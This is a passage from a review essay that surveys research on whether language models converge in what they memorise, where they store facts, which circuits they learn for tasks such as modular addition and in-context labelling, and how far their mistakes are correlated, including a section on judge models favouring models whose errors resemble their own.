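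These figures may not apply to ordinary memorised text. The researchers had removed exact copies, so the models had to rely on near-duplicates and patterns. Text that a corpus repeats hundreds of times may vary less between runs. The five runs may also have had the same starting weights, since the researchers' examples of randomness are data order and hardware. The butterfly-effect experiments suggest that sharing starting weights may not matter much.

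### Six families

In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) applied the 32-token test to 20 models with between 160 million and 32 billion parameters. The models come from six families with public training data: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and three generations of OLMo. The researchers tested each family on samples from its own corpus, so they did not compare which passages different families memorised.

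Larger models memorised more in every family, but the rates differed by up to a factor of 100 between families. StarCoder, which trained only on code, memorised nearly 10% of its samples, and the first OLMo models memorised the least. Part of this gap comes from the text, because code and other highly structured text is easier to memorise than prose. A larger corpus can also lower the rate without reducing the total. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same model size, but it trained on more text and memorised a similar total number of sequences.

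The families were more alike in the kind of text they memorised. The researchers measured how common the tokens in each sequence were, adjusting the figures to compare corpora. Token frequencies in memorised sequences fell in much the same range in Pythia, OpenLLaMA, OLMo 1 and OLMo 2, but not in StarCoder. The researchers had no frequency data for OLMo 3. Within a family, larger models memorised sequences with less common tokens. Chen, Han and Miyao describe this as a shared frequency threshold, but it is only a tendency, since models also memorised some rare sequences and missed some common ones.

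Prose also made up a larger share of the text memorised by larger models. In Pythia, the share rose from 5.5% at 1 billion parameters to 8.6% at 12 billion, and in OpenLLaMA from 22% at 3 billion to 28% at 13 billion.

### The same books in models from different developers

Comparing what different model families memorise requires text that most developers are likely to have used, such as well-known books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that similarly sized models from different organisations memorised the same book to different degrees, even for *Harry Potter*, which had probably been in all their training sets in full. Llama models memorised more than other models of their size, and newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones.

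Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found much closer agreement between three larger models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Across 81 books, the amount memorised from each book correlated between models at 0.90 or more. The models also tended to memorise the same words within a book. A single model does not reproduce exactly the same words every time, so the researchers used its agreement with itself as a ceiling. Agreement between models reached 90–97% of that ceiling.

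These results are compatible. A high correlation means that the same books rank high in each model, which can happen even if one model memorises twice as much of every book. The three models in the second study also memorised similar amounts, but they are all very large, and families may differ more among smaller models. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute the agreement to shared training data. Outsiders cannot confirm this, but it fits the OPT result.

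### Where models keep facts and text

Models that memorise the same book can store it in different places. Chen, Han and Miyao looked for the attention heads that matter most for reciting memorised text. They replaced the output of one head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer and checked how much of the recitation changed. They then compared how the important heads were spread across the layers of different models.

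Models in the same family had similar patterns whatever their size, with a similarity of about 0.9 within Pythia. The three OLMo generations also resembled one another, perhaps because they come from the same developer and share parts of their training recipe. Models from different families were less similar, and StarCoder differed most from the rest. In both Pythia-12B and OLMo 2 13B, the heads that mattered for many kinds of text were most common in the early to middle layers, but OLMo 2 also had some in later layers.

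Some of the difference between families may again come from the text used to test them, because different kinds of text depended on different heads even within one model. In Pythia-12B, the top fifth of heads for one kind of text overlapped with the top fifth for another by only 15% on average, compared with 11% by chance. For two passages of the same kind, the overlap was 68%. Families tested on different mixtures of text could therefore appear to store it differently even if they were built alike. The paper's formula for importance also probably contains a misprint. As printed, it counts the tokens that stay the same after a head is replaced, which would give the highest scores to heads that do nothing.

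*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared how models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families recall facts. Earlier work, mostly on GPT-style models, had found that early feed-forward layers contribute most to recalling a fact. In Qwen-based models, the attention components in the earliest layers contributed more. A tool that edits facts by changing early feed-forward layers may therefore work less well on Qwen, even when Qwen has learned the same facts.

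### Separating memorisation from general processing

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, asked whether memorised material and more general abilities rely on different parts of a model's weights. Their method uses curvature, which measures how quickly the model's error, or loss, rises as its weights change. A small step of length ε in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cε².

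For a single memorised passage, some directions in weight space have high curvature, because a small change along them is enough to disrupt the recitation. Different passages depend on different directions, so each direction's curvature is low when averaged over many passages. For example, if a model has memorised 1,000 passages, and each has its own direction with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for all the others, each direction averages only 0.1. A direction with a moderate curvature of 2 for every passage averages 2. Low average curvature can therefore identify the weights that serve only a few inputs.

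A model with a billion weights has a billion times a billion curvature values, too many to compute. The researchers used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two smaller tables for each weight matrix W. One, A, records how the activations entering the matrix vary together. The other, G, does the same for the gradients, which measure how sensitive the loss is to each of the matrix's outputs. Each table has a set of main directions. Combining direction i of G, with strength λᵢ, and direction j of A, with strength μⱼ, gives one component of W with a curvature of about

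cᵢⱼ = λᵢ μⱼ

The researchers ranked the components by curvature, kept the top ones needed to reach a chosen share of the total curvature, and removed the rest. For example, if the strengths are 4 and 1 for G and 3 and 1 for A, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first accounts for 60% of that total, so a 60% target keeps only that component.

They first tested the method on image classifiers trained with random labels on 10% of the images. A network can only learn such labels by memorising them. Removing low-curvature components cut the share of random labels the classifiers reproduced from 82% to 3.5%, and the classifiers then gave about two-thirds of these images the correct label. Accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 72%.

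Researchers kept 60% of the curvature in parts of three late feed-forward layers of the language model OLMo 2 7B. The table shows how much of its original score the model retained on several kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original score remaining |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
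| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The effect on factual recall was between the effects on recitation and logic. Like a memorised passage, a fact is a specific item that a model cannot work out, but the model can express it in many wordings. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, dropping by 78% for the chief executives of companies, and barely changed on common relations, such as a country and its largest city.

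The arithmetic result is harder to interpret. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The unedited model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues could not tell which, and the answer is relevant to whether models reason by shared procedures.

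The edit also did some general damage. Perplexity on ordinary text (e raised to the power of the loss) rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 17%. This damage probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because scores on logic stayed steady.

The researchers examined each model separately, so the results do not show whether low-curvature components differ between seeds. There is some reason to expect that they do, because rare facts depend on these components and the PolyPythias seeds disagreed most on rare tokens. But even if each run stores its contents differently, the contents can still match, as they do for memorised books. A researcher could test whether storage differs by fitting a map between two seeds, as in stitching, and checking whether it carries over common facts better than rare ones. The result would also be relevant to hazardous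 facts, some of which are rare in training data.

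## Do models reason by the same procedures?

Two models that know the same facts may still work out an answer in different ways. Nobody can list all the ways a language model might solve a problem, so the clearest comparisons come from tiny networks trained on a single mathematical task whose possible solutions people understand.

### Adding on a clock

The most studied task is modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, called the modulus. Hours on a clock have a modulus of 12, so 8 + 6 is 2. A network can solve the task by treating numbers as angles. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is 240 degrees and 6 is 180 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 hours.

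Neel Nanda and colleagues found this clock method in small transformers. The network represents a number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. It then finds the position of the sum by trigonometry:

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Each possible answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

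With a larger modulus, one circle is not enough to separate the right answer clearly from its neighbours. If the modulus is 59, an answer that is off by one scores 0.994, compared with 1 for the right answer. Networks therefore use several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On a circle where each number is 17 places further round than the one before, an answer that is off by one scores −0.24.

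### The pizza method

The clock method has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described networks that avoid this. These networks average the two points, which gives the midpoint between them. Here are four pairs that all add up to 2 on a 12-hour clock:

| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Angle of the midpoint | Midpoint's distance from the centre |
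|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° and 30° | 30° | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 240° and 180° | 210° | 0.87 |
| 3 + 11 | 90° and 330° | 30° | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 120° and 300° | None | 0 |

All four midpoints lie on one line through the centre, which meets the circle at 30 and 210 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 60 degrees, the position of 2. The midpoints of pairs with a different sum lie on a different line, and the lines cut the circle into slices like a pizza. The network can double an angle t without multiplying, because cos 2t is close to |cos t| − |sin t|, and a transformer's feed-forward layers can easily compute absolute values.

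The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 4 and 10 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the first pair sums to 2 on a clock and the second to 8. The score for each answer is the clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is zero for opposite pairs. Extra circles compensate, because two numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the three main circles, a pizza network got 91.4% of sums right and a clock network got them all right.

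The network's design largely determined which method it learned. Zhong and colleagues varied how much a one-layer transformer could use attention, from a fixed average of the inputs to ordinary attention. Networks with little attention mostly learned the pizza method, and those with more learned the clock method. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the clock method. Some networks seemed to mix the two. Many used neither, since only about a third of the one-layer networks and 6–12% of deeper ones arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others placed them along a line or a twisted curve, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

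### Combining shuffles

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two things of some kind into a third of the same kind. Shuffling is another. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing any two in succession gives one of the same 120. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks on the operations of seven groups in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023).

The network uses a generalised clock method. Each element a of a group can be represented by a matrix M(a), so that combining two elements means multiplying their matrices. The network looks up M(a) and M(b) and multiplies them to get M(ab). It then compares the result with every possible answer c by computing the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of M(ab)M(c)⁻¹, which is largest when c is the right answer. In modular addition, each matrix is a rotation, and this procedure is the clock method.

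Most groups have several such sets of matrices. The simplest set for shuffles replaces each matrix with a single number, 1 if an even number of swaps produces the shuffle and −1 if an odd number does. Knowing this number rules out half the possible answers. Another set uses 4 × 4 matrices and identifies the shuffle exactly. Across 50 seeds, the networks most often learned these two sets, but some learned other sets or more than two. The order they learned them in also varied.

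Chughtai and colleagues distinguished strong universality, in which all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they follow the same principles but differ in the details. Their results supported only the weak kind. A researcher who fully understood one network would know what kind of circuit to look for in the next, but not which matrices it used.

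### One algorithm or several?

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on shuffles of five cards and reached a different conclusion about the procedure. Sorting the 120 possible shuffles by where they send the first card gives five sets of 24, which mathematicians call cosets. They concluded that the networks use cosets to identify the answer and do not multiply matrices.

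Both teams studied networks trained in the same way, so they disagree about how to interpret the same kind of network. The original evidence left some room for doubt. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, M(ab) accounted for only 11% of the variation in the main group of neurons, while M(a) and M(b) separately accounted for 77%. However, removing the M(ab) part ruined the network's answers.

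*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that all the known solutions to modular addition follow one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us split one large calculation into smaller ones. For example, to add 8 and 6 modulo 12, we can use their remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Dividing by 3 leaves remainders of 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Dividing by 4 leaves 0 and 2, which also add up to 2. The answer is 2, because it is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases.

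This works exactly only if the modulus has suitable factors, and 59 has none. The researchers argue that networks do something similar with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. Each circle narrows the answer down to such a set, and the right answer is the only number that fits all the circles well. They proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks followed this pattern, except for the simplest design. That design, with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs, used every possible circle.

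In this account, the clock and pizza methods are two ways to carry out the same plan. The account may also cover the networks trained on shuffles, since ordinary cosets are a special case of approximate ones. But McCracken and colleagues trained networks only on modular addition, and they present the extension to all groups as a conjecture.

Much of the same team went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), concluding that the clock method does not arise naturally in practice. They analysed the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention, including in two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the clock and pizza methods. In both, the points for each circle filled a flat disc, as the pizza method predicts.

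That conclusion seems too strong, because the published networks still differ in their outputs. The distance between the two input numbers affects the correct answer's score much more in the pizza network than in the clock network. The two networks may begin in the same way and diverge later. A design that feeds in the two numbers side by side, without adding or averaging them, also produced a different shape, a doughnut-like surface in four dimensions.

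### Numbers in language models

Language models learn about numbers from ordinary text, and they also represent numbers in repeating patterns. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how models represent the numbers from 0 to 999 at the input stage. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different lengths. Waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers stood out in every model they tested, including GPT-2, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, several non-transformer designs, and older systems that assign each word a fixed list of numbers.

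The same pattern appeared when the researchers counted how often each number occurs in a corpus, so it is weaker evidence of convergence between developers than it looks. People write some numbers, such as multiples of 10, more often than nearby numbers, and a model can pick up the pattern from these frequencies without learning arithmetic.

The researchers then tested whether a probe could read a number's last digit from its representation. They trained their own models of about 300 million parameters each on the same 10 billion tokens. The table gives the probe's accuracy as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance. Muon and AdamW are optimizers, Mamba-2 is a newer version of Mamba, the LSTM is an older design without attention, and word2vec is one of the older word systems.

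| Model | Training text | Reading the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Muon) | Original | 0.85 |
| Transformer (AdamW) | Original | 0.72 |
| Mamba-2 (AdamW) | Original | 0.80 |
| word2vec | Original | 0.29 |
| LSTM (AdamW) | Original | About 0 |
| Transformer (Muon) | At most one number in each passage | 0.45 |
| Transformer (Muon) | Numbers swapped between passages | 0.29 |
| Transformer (Muon) | Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | About 0 |

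All these models had the repeating pattern, and at a period of 10 it was stronger in the LSTM than in the transformer. The Fourier transform and the probe give different results because the transform depends on averages, while the probe has to classify individual numbers. Suppose that along some direction, even numbers average 1 and odd numbers average −1. If individual numbers differ from these averages by about 0.1, a cutoff at 0 separates even from odd perfectly. If they differ by about 100, the averages are still 2 apart, but the cutoff classifies barely more than half the numbers correctly. Fu and colleagues proved that the repeating pattern is necessary for a linear probe to work but does not guarantee that one will.

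Two models can therefore share a pattern that only one of them could use for arithmetic. In published models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, probes recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly, so large models from different developers share more than the pattern. But a probe shows only that the information is available, not what procedure the model applies to it.

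### The same procedure in three language models

The best evidence for a shared procedure in language models comes from in-context learning, in which a model learns a rule from examples in its prompt. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied three base models from different developers, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They gave each model up to twelve sentences, each followed by a made-up label, and then a new sentence to label. For example, cheerful sentences might have the label "foo" and gloomy ones "bar".

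All three models use the prompt as a lookup table. An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" at each earlier position, then copies a "value" from the positions that match. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the type of each sentence, such as cheerful, into the position of the label that follows it. The type serves as the key and the label as the value. About ninety heads in later layers then compare the new sentence's type with the keys and copy the labels that match. About two dozen other heads counteract the most recent label, which would otherwise have too much influence.

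Gao and Gao tested this by moving keys and values between pairs of prompts. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the values carried most of the effect on the answer. When they replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other type, the keys carried most of the effect. Replacing a sentence with another of the same type hardly affected the answer.

The heads that do each job differ between the models, so a tool that monitors a particular head in Qwen could not be switched to the head with the same number in Llama. The agreement is unlikely to come mainly from the web text that the three developers' training data probably had in common, since a small transformer that Gao and Gao trained from scratch developed the same main parts. More likely, the models agree because attention is already a mechanism for looking things up, so a transformer needs little more to solve this task.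 The study covers only the choice between two labels, and about 40% of the effect of changing the new sentence's type bypassed the heads that do the lookup.

*What, Where, and How* (2026) reports that two models tested on computer code, one from the Qwen family and one from DeepSeek, also used similar procedures in different layers. Largely the same programming concepts had dedicated circuits in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But most of the concept processing was in layers 17–19 in Qwen and layers 6–7 in DeepSeek.

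### Counting attention heads

Other researchers compare circuits by size. In one task from *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models completed sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", where the answer is "Anna". The researchers took the outputs of a few attention heads from a second prompt, which repeated Anna's name instead of Tom's, and inserted them at the last word of the first prompt. If the model then preferred "Tom", those heads were enough to carry the answer. The circuit size is the smallest number of heads that passes this test in more than a chosen share of cases.

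OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models of the same design, which differed from one another only in their seeds, all got at least 98.9% of the sentences right. With the threshold at 90%, OpenAI's model needed three heads and each of the other five needed two. OpenAI used a different training recipe, so the seed may not explain that difference. With the threshold at 95%, some of the five models needed two heads and others needed three, and only the seed differed among them.

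The difference in the number of heads is weaker evidence of different procedures than it may seem. If the best pair of heads works 94% of the time in one model and 96% in another, the models fall on opposite sides of a 95% threshold despite being nearly the same. One of the five models went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training, while its accuracy hardly changed. Two heads in one model may also do the same work as three in another. The test covers only the heads that deliver the answer at the last word, and does not trace how the model found it.

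The number of components needed for a task also varied in other networks that He and colleagues tested. Thirty small recurrent networks learned to tell whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All were perfectly accurate, but ten needed two units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four. To recall a country's capital, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model needed two attention heads, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions needed three.

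Differences between circuits can also come from the method used to find them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using words of different frequency. Within a model, the circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated searches with words of the same frequency. A circuit found with one set of words still generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

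*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result for variants of the name task. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another, even within a single model. The two findings are compatible, because changing how common the words are alters a task less than changing its form. They also suggest that checking whether a circuit found under one condition still works under another is a better test than counting heads. Comparing two models this way is harder, because it requires matching their parts first.

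### Do models agree on the question but not the reasoning?

Small circuits are far from the reasoning that people use language models for. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They concluded that models share a way of processing inputs but not a way of reasoning.

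The paper's main evidence is that CKA between models is lower in later layers than in earlier ones. It divides each model's layers at the first one where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly, calling the layers before this point pre-decision and the rest post-decision. Across 91 pairs of models, CKA averaged 0.875 in the pre-decision layers and 0.274 in the post-decision layers.

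Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Mathematics showed the reverse, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, whereas science questions can be solved in many ways. They acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. For common-sense problems, the difference between hard and easy was only 0.007, so the main pattern is clear in just two of the four subjects.

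Models can arrange their activations alike and still follow different procedures, as the two networks adding single digits did. They could also follow the same procedure and have a low CKA score in their late layers, which prepare the next token. Usama and Chang recorded activations at the last token of the question, before the models had written anything, so the late layers may mostly reflect how each model begins its reply. In a mathematics problem, much of the reasoning happens in the text the model then writes, which the study did not compare.

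Another problem for this reading is that the models had a higher average CKA with one another when their weights were random (0.864) than after training (0.612). Untrained models have no reasoning to share, so a high score can come from the design of the models and the form of the inputs. Likewise, a lower score after training need not mean that the models reason differently. The scores may also include the chance inflation that Gröger and colleagues found, because the models have thousands of dimensions per layer, there were only 800 problems, and Usama and Chang did not subtract a chance level.

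The boundary between the two stages is also uncertain because it depends on a probe for correctness. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's successes and failures with only 66% accuracy, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. If the signal is also weak within each model, the choice of "decision" layer may be partly arbitrary. The same study also reports an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.274 it reports after the decision.

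Usama and Chang also removed the directions that best predicted correctness, which changed only 1.5–5.5% of answers. They took this to mean that models share information about correctness without using it. But a direction can predict correctness because it reflects how difficult a question looks, which a model doesn't need to know to work out the answer. Removing that direction would therefore change few answers whether or not the models reasoned alike.

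The study is good evidence that a high CKA score does not imply shared reasoning, but it does not show that models reason differently. To show that, researchers would have to trace how two models solve the same problem and compare the intermediate steps.

### When does a task force one procedure?

Fu and colleagues tested this directly by training transformers from scratch only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the models read them in blocks of three digits, so finding the last block of a sum meant adding modulo 1,000. For example, 789 + 500 is 1,289, so the model has to write 289 and carry 1. With both optimizers they tried, the models learned the same repeating patterns, and probes could recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

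When the numbers and their sum had at most three digits, each fitted in a single block and nothing wrapped around. The results depended on the optimizer and the seed. With one optimizer, the models learned patterns unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With the other, the model trained from one seed learned to add new pairs of numbers, but the model trained from the second seed never did. There were only about 500,000 possible pairs, and the models were trained on each about a thousand times, so they could also memorise their training examples.

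The number base also mattered. Models that added in base 15 learned patterns based on 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the patterns were arbitrary; unlike 15, 16 is not a product of smaller numbers with no common factor. The main experiment used only two seeds for each optimizer, and shared patterns do not prove that the circuits are identical. Still, these experiments are the clearest evidence that a small change to a task can determine whether separate training runs converge.

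Models seem to learn the same procedure when a task contains a step that they cannot avoid and that their design can carry out efficiently in only one way. Long addition has such a step. So does labelling sentences from examples in the prompt, because the labels are arbitrary and the model has to look them up. Procedures can differ when models are able to memorise the answers or combine several partial methods, as with the matrices for shuffles. Even when models share a procedure, details such as which circles, matrices or heads they use depend on the training run.

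## Do models make the same mistakes?

Two models can reach a correct answer in different ways, so agreement on correct answers is weak evidence that they work alike. If each gets 90% of questions right and their errors are unrelated, both will still be right on 81% of them. Shared mistakes are more informative because a question usually has several wrong answers, and accuracy doesn't explain why two models would choose the same one.

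### Two measures of shared error

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. If the models chose at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree 1/3 of the time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used all the questions and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their score, CAPA, is

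CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, averaged over questions. Expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)m

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the right answer, and m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as two unrelated models of the same accuracy.

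Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right, and always put all their probability on one option:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 72 |
| Only the first right | 8 |
| Only the second right | 8 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 8 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4 |

The two models give the same wrong answer on 8 of the 12 questions (67%) that both get wrong. Over all the questions, they agree 80% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%, so CAPA is 0.42.

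CAPA can be positive just because some questions are harder than others. If two models both got the same half of the questions right and each got 60% of the other half right, with unrelated errors, CAPA would be 0.15, while Kim and colleagues' measure would stay at 1/3. Both measures rise if one wrong option is more tempting than the rest.

### Accuracy, developer and architecture

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, run by Stanford. They then separated the effects of developer, architecture and accuracy with a regression.

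| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement from random wrong choices | 13% | 33% |
| Increase for the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase for the same architecture | 7.6 points | Not tested |
| Increase if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

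On Helm, models' accuracy mattered much more than their developer for whether they made the same mistakes. Independence is hard to judge in these data, since models with the same architecture may also share a base model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

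Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models on both sets of questions. The trend was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and models built on Mamba seemed to show it too. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the researchers doubted that difficulty explained the trend. Both this study and the previous one drew their models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, so they do not confirm each other independently.

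### Wrong answer keys and tempting options

If the answer key is wrong on a question, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same mistake. This affects accurate models most. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 questions out of 100 and the models answer both correctly. Those questions account for 2 of the 40 errors recorded for a model that scores 60%, but 2 of the 8 recorded for one that scores 92%. Wrong answer keys could therefore explain part of the increase in shared mistakes as accuracy rises.

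Agreement on a tempting wrong option is harder to dismiss, because it may come from something the models all learned. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although for 98% of the questions at least one model was right.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for tempting wrong options. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide. The pairs still shared more errors than expected, by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The correction is strict in that it also removes any misconception that all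 the models share. But it doesn't remove shared difficulty, so some of the excess may come from questions that were hard for both models in a pair.

The format of a test can also create shared errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options given to 24 models. The study found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain answer letters. Most of this preference came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

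Leaked questions affect the two measures differently. A model that has memorised the right answer doesn't get the question wrong, so Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't count that question. If both models have memorised the same answers, CAPA can rise because they are right on the same questions.

### Numerical estimates

Questions with numerical answers have no tempting options. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, 529 questions whose answers people can only estimate. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer of 1,000 when the correct answer is 100 has an error of +1.

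All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. With this trend removed, the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60–0.69. Models from the same family did not make clearly more similar errors than models from different families. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, and removing those questions changed the models' shared error on each question by only about 5%. The shared errors could come from similar training text or from the wording of the questions.

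Such errors do not average out. Combining thirty answers from one model typically reduced its error by 1.7%. If the answers had independent errors and no shared bias, combining them would have reduced it by 74–79%.

### Forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from three developers (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast 568 yes-or-no events from the forecasting website Metaculus. The events had already been decided, between 2019 and 2025. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors correlated at 0.74–0.82. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, which he takes from earlier research.

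Much of this correlation may come from the calculation, because both errors subtract the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters choose probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.25, ignoring the events and each other. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 0.0625, so their errors correlate at

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8

Two forecasters with nothing in common would therefore look as similar as the three models. Real forecasts contain information about the events, so this does not show how much of the observed correlation is artificial. But it makes the comparison with humans doubtful, because human errors calculated this way would share the outcome too. A range as low as 0.1–0.3 probably reflects a different calculation or a different kind of question. Fortuna and Bertalanič's figures largely avoid the problem, because removing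 the errors' trend with the true value also removes the correlation that comes from sharing that value.

The training data may also have included some of the outcomes. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were correct and almost certain. Without those, the average correlation was 0.78 instead of 0.77, so leaked outcomes probably don't explain the correlation. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

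Newer models also tend to make similar forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities for 113 events, while Grok 4 differed more. Grok 4 ranked third by itself, but removing it from the best combination of models worsened the forecasts more than removing any other model. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' football forecasts correlated at 0.94. These correlations are between forecasts, not errors, and good forecasters with the same evidence should agree. One of the seven did about as well as bookmakers' odds, so much of the agreement is probably shared knowledge.

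### Models that grade other models

Developers often use one model, called a judge, to grade other models' answers. Goel and colleagues had nine open-weight judges grade 39 models' answers to questions from many subjects. The judges had no answer key, so they had to decide from their own knowledge whether each answer was right.

The judge models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between CAPA and the marks averaged 0.84, partly because better models resemble good judges more. Controlling for accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51%, against 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

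Shared errors can produce this bias even if the judge cannot detect that an answer came from a related model. Kim and colleagues showed this by using a judge model's answers as the answer key. A wrong answer then counts as right whenever the judge makes the same mistake, which inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own developer or family. Models stronger than the judge lose marks when they correctly answer questions the judge gets wrong.

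### Has the rise with capability continued?

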